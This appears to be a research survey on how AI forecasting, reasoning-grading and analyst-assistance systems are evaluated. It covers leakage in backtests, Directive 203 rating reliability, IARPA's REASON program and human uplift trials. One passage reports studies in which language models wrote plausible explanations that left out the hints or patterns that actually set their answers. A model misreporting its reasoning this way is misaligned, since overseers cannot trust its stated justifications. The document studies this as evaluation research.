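Several earlier claims of parity came from backtesting, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. Developers like this method because they can test thousands of questions in a day instead of waiting months for the outcomes. But the answer can leak in if the model learned about the event in training or its search tool finds a page that was updated afterward. For example, a system forecasting an election might be limited to articles published before the vote, but one of those pages could still have a sidebar of recent headlines that names the winner.

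Telling a model to pretend it does not know the outcome is not enough. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to do this.

Leaked information can account for an AI system's small lead over human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system had matched or exceeded expert forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better) on two past rounds of ForecastBench. It also reported leaked information in 1.65% of the system's search results. A forecast can draw on many search results, so leaks may have affected a larger share of the questions. If they gave away the answers to 3% of the questions and reduced a typical error of 0.11 to zero on each, they would account for the entire lead.

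The developers also tested the system on 64 live market questions, which avoids the problem. But they compared it with market prices instead of superforecasters, and acknowledged that 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. Metaculus considers this the most careful of the backtesting claims.

Another claim that a model outperformed the human crowd may have depended on a statistical correction. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The researchers then applied a correction to the model's probabilities, which lowered its score to 0.0934, but they did not apply one to the crowd's forecasts. The result also did not hold in an informal test on other questions.

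Backtesting is still useful for development. Metaculus lists several systems that did well on live questions after their builders backtested them with strict limits on later information. But backtesting is much weaker evidence of parity with people than a live contest is. ACE required every forecast to be made before the outcome was known. ForecastBench and FutureEval have the same requirement, so leaked outcomes can't plausibly explain their 2026 results.

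## Rating the quality of an argument

Suppose an analyst predicts a missile test in May because the country's last two tests were in May. The country does test a missile in May, but only because talks with its neighbor collapsed in April. The forecast gets a good Brier score even though the argument for it was poor. A good argument can also lead to a forecast that scores badly, since an event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five.

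ACE could rank forecasters by their results because luck mostly evens out over a hundred questions. Luck can still decide whether a single report turns out to be right, and many intelligence questions, such as why a foreign leader made a decision, never get a confirmed answer. Intelligence agencies therefore also tried to grade the reasoning itself.

### Directive 203 and its rating scale

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out the agencies' official criteria. It lists nine standards of "analytic tradecraft", and every agency must evaluate its own reports against them. ODNI issued the first version in 2007, after Congress demanded reforms in response to the failures over September 11 and Iraq.

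| Standard | What a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | The quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| Uncertainty | How likely the main judgments are, and why they are uncertain |
| Assumptions | A clear distinction between reported information and the analyst's own assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | An assessment of other plausible explanations or outcomes |
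| Relevance | The implications for the customer |
| Logic | A clear main message with coherent reasoning, including significant contrary information |
| Consistency | How the judgments compare with those in earlier reports |
| Accuracy | The most accurate judgments the information allows, stated precisely |
| Visuals | Maps, charts or tables where they help |

ODNI also wrote a rating scale for these standards but has not published it. Tim van Gelder, a leader of the University of Melbourne's team in CREATE, describes it as a 26-page document with four levels for most standards, from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (3). Two raters agree on an evaluation, and a third checks it.

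Here is an invented paragraph to try the standards on:

> The navy will likely close the strait to tankers this summer. A port official reports that the navy has ordered 200 sea mines, and two minelaying ships moved to the southern base in April. The navy wants higher oil prices before the election. We have high confidence that a closure is very likely by August.

The paragraph handles uncertainty badly. In the directive's vocabulary, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so the paragraph gives two probabilities for nearly the same event. Its last sentence also combines a level of confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence, with a likelihood, which concerns the event. The directive prohibits this because readers confuse the two.

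The paragraph is also weak on assumptions. Its sentence about oil prices reads like reported information, but the paragraph gives no source for it. The argument depends on the motive given in that sentence, because a navy might also buy mines to defend its own ports. The paragraph offers no alternative explanations either, although the ships may have moved for an exercise.

Suppose the analyst adds, "The ships may be preparing for an exercise, but we consider this less likely." One rater might give credit because the report now names an alternative and compares its likelihood. Another might object that the analyst doesn't explain why the alternative is less likely. Both readings of the standard are reasonable, so the same report could receive different marks.

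### How well raters agree

This kind of grading assumes that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces accurate judgments. Van Gelder found no published research on the scale's reliability from before 2017, when his team, SWARM, began to study it.

SWARM recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities or arts and experience marking essays. They spent two hours practicing on sample reports until they seemed to agree on how to apply the scale. Each then rated the same 64 reports over four days without discussing them. Individuals and teams had written the reports on SWARM's online platform in response to four hypothetical intelligence problems. SWARM left out the consistency standard because there were no earlier reports to compare them with.

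SWARM measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports rather than differences between raters. It is 1 if the raters all agree on each report's score, and about 0 if the scores don't depend on the report. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor, values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good, and values above 0.75 are excellent.

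| Number of raters averaged | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.366, so nearly two thirds of their variation came from something other than the reports. Averaging several raters' scores helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's generosity. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) under a standard formula. This gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15, close to what SWARM observed.

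Removing one bad criterion, the standard on visuals, raised the coefficient for three raters from 0.61 to 0.76. Doubling the number of raters to six while keeping the full scale raised it only slightly more, to 0.77.

Agreement between raters could be better or worse inside the agencies. Agency raters have more experience with the scale and discuss their marks, but the reports they rate are harder to assess. SWARM's problems included all the information needed to solve them, while a real report may depend on facts the rater has never seen.

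### Whether the standards capture good reasoning

Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the raters share. If all 15 give extra marks for headings, their average will be very reliable but will overrate arguments that have headings.

SWARM's raters suspected something like this. In a discussion afterward, they complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said it rewarded separating information under headings even when the writer had done it badly. Another had seen a report score highly for its clear message although it didn't answer the question. They also noticed that an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it could score higher than one who tried to explain it and made a mistake.

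The "accuracy" standard correlated only weakly with the others. Its three levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how clearly a report commits to a judgment. A rater usually can't know whether the judgment is true, so a clear but false conclusion could apparently get full marks.

Van Gelder points out that adding up the marks creates another problem. Eight of the standards are worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum total of 24. A report with terrible logic and excellent marks on everything else would score 21. Multiplying the marks would give that report a zero, but it would also give a zero to a well-argued report with no charts. A rule could instead require at least a "good" mark for logic, though someone would have to decide which standards need a minimum mark.

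Some evidence supports the scale. In another SWARM study, its scores broadly matched the judgments of team members who assessed the reports in a different way. But those judgments were only a rough check, and there is no independent measure of a report's true quality. *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) found that 108 intelligence professionals strongly endorsed the standards. This shows that the standards make sense to people who do the work, but not that a high score means good reasoning.

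### Comparing arguments about problems with known answers

If good reasoning produces accurate judgments, the better of two arguments should usually support the better answer. CREATE's researchers could test this on problems with known solutions.

*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM's main experiment. Teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to solve 17 problems, including logic puzzles, a checkers position, and a photograph whose location they had to find. They produced 279 written arguments averaging 162 words. Raters then saw two arguments about the same problem and, instead of scoring them on a scale, chose the one that justified its answer better.

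| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 218 online workers | 6 researchers who had taught logic |
| Problems | 17 | 9 |
| Chose the argument with the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Agreement between raters | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Median time per choice | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

Guessing would give 50% for both accuracy and agreement. The table exaggerates the experts' advantage because they rated only the problems closest to their own field. On the nine problems that both groups rated, a separate analysis gives 66% for novices and 76% for experts. SWARM's earlier report, *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), gives higher overall figures of 68% and 78%, partly because it counted the majority's choice instead of each rater's choice.

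The experts did worst on a probability puzzle that few teams solved. In the puzzle, groups A and B have 100 people each, and 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a flying license. A person chosen at random from all 200 has no license, and the task is to work out how likely it is that the person belongs to group A.

One team argued briefly and correctly that 80 of the 120 people without a license are in group A, so the probability is 67%. Another team defined its symbols, named Bayes' theorem and substituted the numbers, but it used the formula for a person who *has* a license and got 25%. The second argument looks more rigorous, and a rater who doesn't work through the problem could easily prefer it. Across all the pairs of arguments for this problem, experts chose the one with the more accurate answer only 44% of the time.

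These results support a connection between good arguments and right answers, but they don't show how strong it is on real intelligence questions. The raters saw the problem as well as the arguments, so some could have solved it themselves and chosen the argument that reached their own answer. Someone rating a report on a foreign leader's intentions can't work out the answer that way.

Length was also a fairly good guide to accuracy. An argument's word count had a correlation of 0.27 with the accuracy of its answer. The correlation was 0.34 for how often novices chose the argument and 0.41 for how often experts did. Marcoci and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict raters' choices from 121 features of the language, such as comparisons with past cases. The model predicted better than word count when its training data included other arguments about the same problems, but it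 had difficulty matching word count on new problems.

Comparing every pair of arguments takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 arguments and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues reduced this number by sorting arguments as they arrived. If A beats B and B beats C, their method assumes that A beats C and skips that comparison. With three novices judging each pair, it needs about 2,000 judgments for 100 arguments and 30,000 for 1,000. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with rankings based on every pair, but only 0.58 when a single novice judged each pair.

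The method's assumption held for 90% of triplets among experts and 74% among novices. If these figures are the share of all triplets whose three choices were consistent with one another, the novices did about as well as coin flips, which would give 75%.

CREATE's other teams tried to make arguments easier to inspect. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes George Mason University's system, which linked each piece of evidence to the conclusion it supported and showed the assumptions and missing information. A reader could then find the exact step to dispute, but someone still had to judge whether that step was sound.

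### REASON

IARPA still regarded the measurement problem as unsolved when CREATE ended. Its *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning RFI* (2021) asked researchers for ways to measure the reasoning in reports on real, complex issues. IARPA wanted methods that would work even if nobody ever learned the truth, and was less interested in artificial problems that came with all the relevant information, like most of those in SWARM's experiments. It also asked how well raters using each method agreed, and how the method distinguished good reasoning from good writing.

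Steven Rieber, CREATE's program manager, was the contact for the request, and the answers were meant to help shape the tests for a possible new program. REASON followed in 2023. Each of its test problems includes an analytic question and a draft report for the systems to comment on. GovConWire's *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* gives the original announcement's figure of about 20 problems per testing cycle. IARPA later changed this to about 25 for each of three tasks, according to its answers to bidders' questions.

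In the first task, a system finds up to eight pieces of evidence missing from the draft and ranks them by importance. The score is a version of discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines. Usually, an item at rank *i* adds its relevance divided by log₂(*i* + 1) to the total, and the tester divides that total by the best possible one. Suppose only two relevant items exist, each with a relevance of 1, and a system ranks them first and third. Its total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so it scores 0.92. IARPA's version also gives less credit for evidence that repeats an earlier item.

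The testers search for evidence by hand, then add any better evidence the performers' systems find. This avoids the fault Lin found in TREC's lists of supporting documents, where a correct answer could fail because nobody had listed its source.

In the second task, a system identifies up to eight strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. The testers have their own list, but IARPA promised not to penalize valid points missing from it. IARPA also required systems to distinguish real strengths from apparent ones, for example by telling a well-reasoned report from one that is merely well written or persuasive.

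The third task is to turn these findings into useful comments, which raters check for correctness, appropriateness and clarity. In a final exam for each phase, people write reports with the system's help, and raters score the reports on six of Directive 203's standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. IARPA left out visuals, the standard that had most reduced agreement in SWARM's study, though perhaps only because REASON deals with text.

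When a bidder asked whether several people would judge the relevance of evidence, IARPA replied only that designers and raters would make a qualitative assessment and that performers would get the details later. The public documents don't show how many raters the program uses or how well they agree.

As of early December 2026, IARPA does not appear to have published any results from REASON either. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the work was planned to take 42 months, so the program could not have finished on schedule before November 2026. IARPA's program page describes the goals and the independent tests but does not list the winning teams.

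### Grading the reasoning that models write

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts the nine standards of Directive 203 into a checklist for AI systems, with the same marks from 0 to 3. For example, a program that summarizes documents does well on assumptions if it links each summary to its source reports and includes information about its data and model. It does badly on alternatives if it offers only one summary of ambiguous material. But the examples are hypothetical, and many of the criteria concern a system's documentation rather than the quality of a particular argument.

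Newer tests examine the arguments themselves. *DREAM* (2026), a method for grading long research reports written by AI agents, addresses IARPA's question about separating reasoning from writing. In one experiment, its developers put circular arguments and unsupported claims into reports while keeping the prose fluent. RACE, an existing grader, lowered its scores by only about 9% on average and scored several of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones. *DREAM*'s reasoning score fell by about 40%.

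This is good evidence that a grader can mistake fluent prose for sound reasoning. It is weaker evidence that *DREAM* measures reasoning well, because the same developers designed both the grader and the flaws. There is also no correct size for the drop, so it would be more informative to know how often each grader preferred the sound report and whether human experts agreed.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) comes closer to REASON's second task. It weakens the explanations in reports on computer security incidents without changing the conclusions, then tests whether a language model's comments identify the defects. This resembles REASON, but teachers do much the same when they comment on essays. One method of weakening the reports was to remove words such as "because" and "therefore". A model might notice the missing words without understanding the argument, so a harder test would keep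 those words in an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow.

Pairwise comparison is now common in AI testing, where people or models choose the better of two answers. Its resemblance to SWARM's method isn't evidence of influence either, since psychologists and examiners were comparing pairs decades earlier. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that people agreed with one another 81% of the time, excluding ties, the same rate as SWARM's experts. But they were choosing the better answer overall, so the figure is little evidence of how well people agree on reasoning. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes, later added rankings adjusted for length and formatting. The adjustment can reduce the advantage of a longer answer, but it can't identify fallacies in well-written answers.

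A language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Directive 203's raters see only the finished report, so they can't tell whether an analyst reached the conclusion first and found the arguments afterward. SWARM's raters had the same limitation. Researchers can investigate this more easily in a model because they can change one detail of the question and run the model again.

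In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, by adding hints to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

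These figures are for older models and particular kinds of hints, so they don't give a general rate for current systems. But they show that a model can write a convincing argument that leaves out what determined its answer. A rater applying Directive 203 could give that argument high marks for logic, and averaging the scores of 15 raters would not reveal the omission.

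## Testing analysts and systems together

Neither the quality of a report nor the software's own score shows whether the software helped the analyst. A skilled analyst might have written the same report with an ordinary search engine, and a system that finds the right facts can still take more of its users' time than it saves if they have to check each fact or struggle with the interface. In HFC's 2019 trial, for example, seeing a model's forecasts did not make the average forecaster more accurate.

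*Human Question Answering Performance Using an Interactive Document Retrieval System* (Smucker, Allan and Dachev, 2012) describes an experiment at TREC in 2007 that estimated how much time checking could take. NIST's assessors had a plain search engine and up to ten minutes for each of 30 complex questions. The researchers then entered the assessors' saved answers in the evaluation as if a question answering system had produced them. On the question of what the musicians Yo-Yo Ma and Itzhak Perlman had in common, the assessor had found 14% of the relevant facts, weighted by importance, after 52 seconds and 73% after 281 seconds.

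For comparison, Smucker and colleagues calculated how quickly someone would come across the facts by reading the other participants' output at 225 words per minute. If users only had to read, the question answering systems were faster than searching. But this advantage could disappear if users also needed time to understand the context of each answer. TREC's ordinary scores measured what the systems returned, so they could not show this.

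### The HITIQA workshops

AQUAINT researchers had begun watching analysts use their systems several years earlier. HITIQA (High-Quality Interactive Question Answering), a program built mainly at the State University of New York at Albany, responded to some questions with follow-up questions. When an analyst asked where al-Qaida had training facilities, the program returned a question about whether to include material on the transfer of weapons and intelligence to al-Qaida as well.

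Small, Strzalkowski and colleagues, in *HITIQA*, describe two three-day workshops in September and October 2003. Four analysts, one of whom missed the second workshop, used the program to write reports on five scenarios, which are tasks written as an analyst would receive them. In one, a division chief at the CIA wants a detailed report on al-Qaida in three weeks.

The analysts worked in very different ways. On the fifth scenario, one asked 11 questions and copied 28 passages into the report, while another asked two and copied 31. Scoring the program's answer to each question would have been a poor measure of the quality of either report.

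The organizers therefore needed a way to judge the reports. *Designing a Realistic Evaluation of an End-to-end Interactive Question Answering System* (Wacholder, Small and colleagues, 2004) introduced cross-evaluation, in which analysts rate their own and their colleagues' reports. The reports averaged 3.92 out of 5, according to Small and Strzalkowski's shorter paper, also titled *HITIQA*. The question answering system itself averaged 3.73 on a questionnaire that partly asked analysts to compare it with the tools they used at work.

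Small and colleagues concluded that HITIQA was already competitive with those tools. The evidence is thin, because the analysts compared the program with their memory of other tools. Nobody at the workshops wrote a report with any other tool, so the 3.92 could reflect the analysts' skill as much as the software's quality. The program's developers also helped run the evaluation.

### Rotating analysts through four systems

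A later workshop added the missing comparison by testing three question answering systems with Google as a baseline. *User-Centered Evaluation of Interactive Question Answering Systems* (Kelly, Kantor and colleagues, 2006) describes the study. It recruited eight US Navy reservists who worked as analysts and were doing their annual two weeks of service. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they used the systems to write reports on eight scenarios about chemical and biological weapons. Kelly and Kantor had both worked on the HITIQA evaluation.

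Every analyst used every system for two days and two scenarios. The numbers in the table stand for the eight analysts.

| | Days 1–2 | Days 3–4 | Days 5–6 | Days 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A, B | C, D | E, F | G, H |
| System 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 |
| System 2 | 4, 7 | 3, 8 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |
| System 3 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 4, 6 | 3, 5 |
| System 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 1, 8 | 2, 7 |

Suppose analyst 1 writes unusually well and earns one point more per report than anyone else. If two analysts had stayed with each system for the whole workshop, analyst 1 would have raised one system's average by half a point. In the rotation, analyst 1 writes an eighth of each system's reports, which raises all four averages by 0.125 and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. An easy scenario doesn't affect the gaps either, because analysts worked on every scenario with all four systems.

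The rotation also put each system first for some analysts and last for others. No two analysts shared a room more than once, and each analyst had a different observer in every block.

This kind of design works best when the effects simply add up. If one system suits experienced searchers and another suits beginners, an average over eight people can hide that difference. Each system's developers trained the analysts to use it, some with a script and others with slides or a printed manual, so differences in training could explain part of any difference between systems.

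### Measuring workload and rating reports

After each scenario, the analysts completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that aviation researchers use to measure pilots' workload. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, frustration and effort. After two scenarios with a system, the analysts also chose the more important factor in each of the 15 possible pairs. A factor's weight is the number of times it was chosen, so one chosen in all five of its pairs makes up a third of the total weight.

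A light workload can mean that the system helped or that the analyst was careless, so the organizers also needed to know how good the reports were. At the end of each two-day block, every analyst read seven reports on each of the two scenarios. They rated each report from 1 to 5 on coverage, irrelevant material, repetition, selectiveness, organization, clarity and overall quality, and then ranked the reports. Groups of four analysts discussed their rankings and tried to agree on a single ranking.

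The reviewers had just researched the same subject in the same documents, so they were well placed to notice omissions. But unlike Directive 203, the list has no separate criterion for sourcing, uncertainty or alternative explanations. When Kelly and colleagues describe the procedure, they also don't mention hiding which system a report came from, and with so few people rotating through four rooms, some reviewers could probably have guessed.

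The workshop was meant to find out which methods could distinguish between systems. Cross-evaluation was sensitive and reliable, and took about 8% of the analysts' time. The questionnaires distinguished the systems on many points and required few resources, although analysts sometimes tired of filling them in eight times. *Questionnaires for eliciting evaluation data from users of interactive question answering systems* (Kelly, Kantor and colleagues, 2009) reports that the questions about the task were even more sensitive than the workload index. Interviews and group discussions gave developers the most useful feedback but took a lot of resources to analyze.

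Other methods were disappointing. The organizers put a small window on each screen where analysts could click a smile or a frown and type a comment while they worked, but it was not effective. Software called Glass Box recorded analysts' keystrokes, the text they copied and every web page they visited. Collecting these records was cheap, but analyzing them would probably cost too much for most evaluations.

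The scenarios were also incomplete. A team of Air Force analysts had written them and others had checked them, but after the first two scenarios, participants were still unsure what kind of report to write. The descriptions explained the subject well but left out details such as who the report was for and how long it should be. From then on, the analysts met before each scenario to agree on these details, and the project director and one analyst wrote a template for the reports. One finished scenario asks for a general report on a country's chemical weapons program, to be written for the Secretary of the Navy by the analyst responsible for that country.

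Without such details, a reviewer who prefers two pages to ten may mark down a report for its length, even though the writer couldn't have known what the customer wanted. TREC's analyst-written topics also lacked these details, but this mattered less because the systems returned lists of facts.

### What eight analysts can show

Cross-evaluation can compare systems with few people because the rotation makes it possible to subtract other influences. In its simplest form, the analysis treats a report's rating as a sum of effects:

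rating = overall average + author + scenario + system + chance

Once the effects of authors and scenarios have been estimated, any remaining difference between two systems' ratings is due to the systems or to chance. Morse, Sun and Kantor (2011) applied statistical adjustments of this kind in an experiment, described in *Using Cross-Evaluation to Evaluate Interactive QA Systems*, and obtained meaningful comparisons with what they called a surprisingly small number of subjects.

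But even a precise comparison for eight people may not hold for other analysts. The reservists were the first to answer an email, and people who volunteer to test software may be unusually comfortable with it. Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that their statistics assumed random samples of analysts and tasks, and that neither sample was random. They had tailored the scenarios to the documents available.

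Those documents were unclassified. They included about 40,000 from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute, and somewhat more from the web. Analysts normally search classified collections too, which are written differently and are missing different information. But a fixed collection gave every system the same material and allowed others to repeat the test, which the live web would not have done.

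The number of analysts is slightly uncertain because the 2009 paper lists only seven. If one dropped out, the rotation limited the effect, since every system lost the same number of reports.

The 2006 paper reports that some systems did well on certain measures and badly on others, without naming a winner. It therefore provides almost no evidence that question answering systems helped analysts more than Google did, though it is good evidence about how to run such a test.

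### Uplift trials in biology

AI evaluators now run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Some of these studies test for safety, because a model that helps a novice do dangerous work may be a threat even if experts find it unremarkable.

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the models' usual safety filters (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that represented skills needed to produce a virus. The organizers used low-risk materials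 and kept the tasks separate from one another.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models did, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Experts and superforecasters surveyed separately expected lower rates, 27% with AI and 12% without, but these were also too high.

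Results on smaller steps were more informative. In the cell-growing task, which had the highest success rate of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they chose afterward, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit fits the data best, but no benefit is also possible.

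During the trial, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The two groups gave similar answers to the workload questions on effort and frustration, which came from the same NASA index used in 2006.

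The effect was much larger on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Four of the sets also had results from experts who used only the internet, and novices with models did better than these experts on three of them.

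The models alone often did better still, so the novices had failed to get the best available answers out of them. Testing only the models would have overstated what these novices could do with their help. But the models' own score also matters for a safety evaluation, because a future user may be more skilled or may let the model do the work.

The results of the two trials are compatible. Participants in Zhang's study could succeed by submitting a correct answer that a model had written, while those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial still had to keep cells alive. But the studies also differed in their participants and problems, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't reflect only the difficulty of laboratory work. Both results depend on the models used, and those in Hong and colleagues' trial are now more than a year old.

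Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies as small, short or both. One of these is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory funded the study, and OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT.

Researchers now have to keep the control group from using AI, which was not a problem for the 2006 workshop. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers, that people can use AI at home, and that bonuses for good results may tempt them to use it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network. Four people in the internet group still admitted to occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

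### Trials of professional work

A 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR used a design closer to the rotation. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Every programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill mostly canceled out.

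The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. HITIQA's analysts had also agreed, with an average rating of 3.83 out of 5, that the program would help them find information faster at work. METR's result is a good reason not to treat such ratings as measurements of speed. It is much weaker evidence about the value of AI to programmers today, because the tools were from early 2025 and the participants already knew their projects unusually well.

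METR later had difficulty repeating the experiment. Some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helped less on the tasks that remained, which would make it look less useful than it was.

The quality of a report is harder to measure than programming time because someone has to judge it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang dealt with this in a 2023 experiment with 453 professionals, who did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Half of them could use ChatGPT for their second task. Experienced people in the same occupations marked the results without knowing who had used it. ChatGPT reduced the time taken by about 40% and raised the quality by about 18%. This method is close to cross-evaluation, but improves on it by using markers who were not participants.

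Tests of newer tools for intelligence analysts don't always compare analysts' work with and without the tool. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, designed with advice from ten analysts, that drafts reports on current events. An expert analyst who edited its text removed less than 2.5% of the content and spent most of the work adding evidence. This suggests that the drafts were a usable starting point. To find out whether they help analysts write better reports, a tester would also need reports that similar analysts had written without them.

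### Baselines, rotation and blind marking

All the trials in the table have a baseline, but they differ in how they assign people and mark the results.

| Study | Baseline | Who worked under which condition | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Google | Everyone used all four systems | Ratings and rankings by fellow analysts |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet without AI | Separate groups | Laboratory measurements by staff who did not know the group |
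| Becker and colleagues | The same programmers without AI | Everyone did both kinds of task | Time taken |
| Noy and Whitney Zhang | Writing without ChatGPT | Separate groups for the second task | Ratings by outside professionals who did not know the group |

A trial can need far fewer participants if they rotate through both conditions. When lasting differences between people account for a share *s* of the variation in scores, a rotated trial with about *n*(1 − *s*) people is as precise as one with two separate groups of *n*. With groups of 75 and *s* at 0.75, that means about 19 people instead of 150, though each does twice as much work.

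The calculation assumes that nothing carries over from one condition to the other. This is reasonable for reports on different subjects and for separate programming tasks. It would have been wrong in the trial by Hong and colleagues, because someone who had learned to grow cells with a model's help would still know how after losing access to it. Hong and colleagues therefore needed separate groups, which required many more people.

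The standard for a fair baseline also differs between the workshop and the newer trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group the same interface with the AI features turned off, because a better screen layout could otherwise be mistaken for better AI. The 2006 workshop compared complete products, including their interfaces. That comparison is more useful to an agency choosing which product to buy, but it can't show whether a system did well because of its answers.

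The same guidelines recommend that markers not know which group produced the work, and suggest a minimum reliability of 0.70. Single raters in SWARM's study of Directive 203 reached only 0.37, so a trial that uses analysts' reports would probably need several raters per report. The guidelines also set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and Hong and colleagues' result for growing cells does not come close to meeting it.

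The connection between AQUAINT's workshops and these trials is only a resemblance. The guidelines draw on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering and do not cite the workshops. Hong and colleagues followed the reporting rules for clinical trials. They also used the NASA workload index, as the workshops did, which is a more specific similarity. But the index has been standard since the 1980s, and the two groups could easily have chosen it independently.

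## Deceptive evidence, planted faults and hidden test sets

Most of the tests described so far involved no deliberate deception, but intelligence analysts may face lying sources or sabotaged software. Testers can imitate these conditions by putting false or conflicting evidence in the test material, or by planting a fault in a system and asking others to find it. Both kinds of test stop working once the answers get out, so testers have to keep the answers secret.

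### Contradiction without deception

NIST lists deception, along with missing or contradictory information, among the problems AQUAINT's technology was meant to manage. But no published AQUAINT test appears to have measured how well systems handled deception. The program's pilot tests covered definitions, relationships, opinions and dialogue, and none is known to have included documents planted to mislead or to have required systems to identify which source was lying.

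In 2007, AQUAINT supported a test of whether systems could recognize contradictions. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) describes the test, which used 800 pairs of a short text and a one-sentence claim. For each pair, a system decided whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. That year's main contest allowed only two answers, so it grouped texts that contradicted the claim with texts that didn't address it. An analyst needs to distinguish a report that doesn't mention a meeting from one that places the supposed participants in different countries.

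The systems did very badly at finding contradictions. Eight organizations submitted 12 sets of answers, and only 72 of the pairs were contradictions, so the systems had 864 chances to find one. They found 101, or 12%. Of the 942 contradictions they reported, only 11% were real, barely better than the 9% expected from picking pairs at random.

NIST's two assessors had some trouble too, disagreeing about 136 of the 800 pairs, for example about whether East Jerusalem counts as Jerusalem. Changing the assessor noticeably changed the ranking of systems, whereas it had hardly affected the ranking when NIST marked short answers. Voorhees concluded that a test with three verdicts needs many more pairs.

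*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008), also partly funded by AQUAINT, describes a program that found 14 of the same 72 contradictions. The program caught three of the five that depended on a negation, but none of the 12 that depended on subtle differences in wording. The researchers also collected 131 contradictions from news stories and other real texts, and concluded that most arise because information changes or because people see an event differently. For example, one report on an explosion in Qana listed more than 50 civilians killed and another listed 28 confirmed dead, but neither figure was necessarily a lie.

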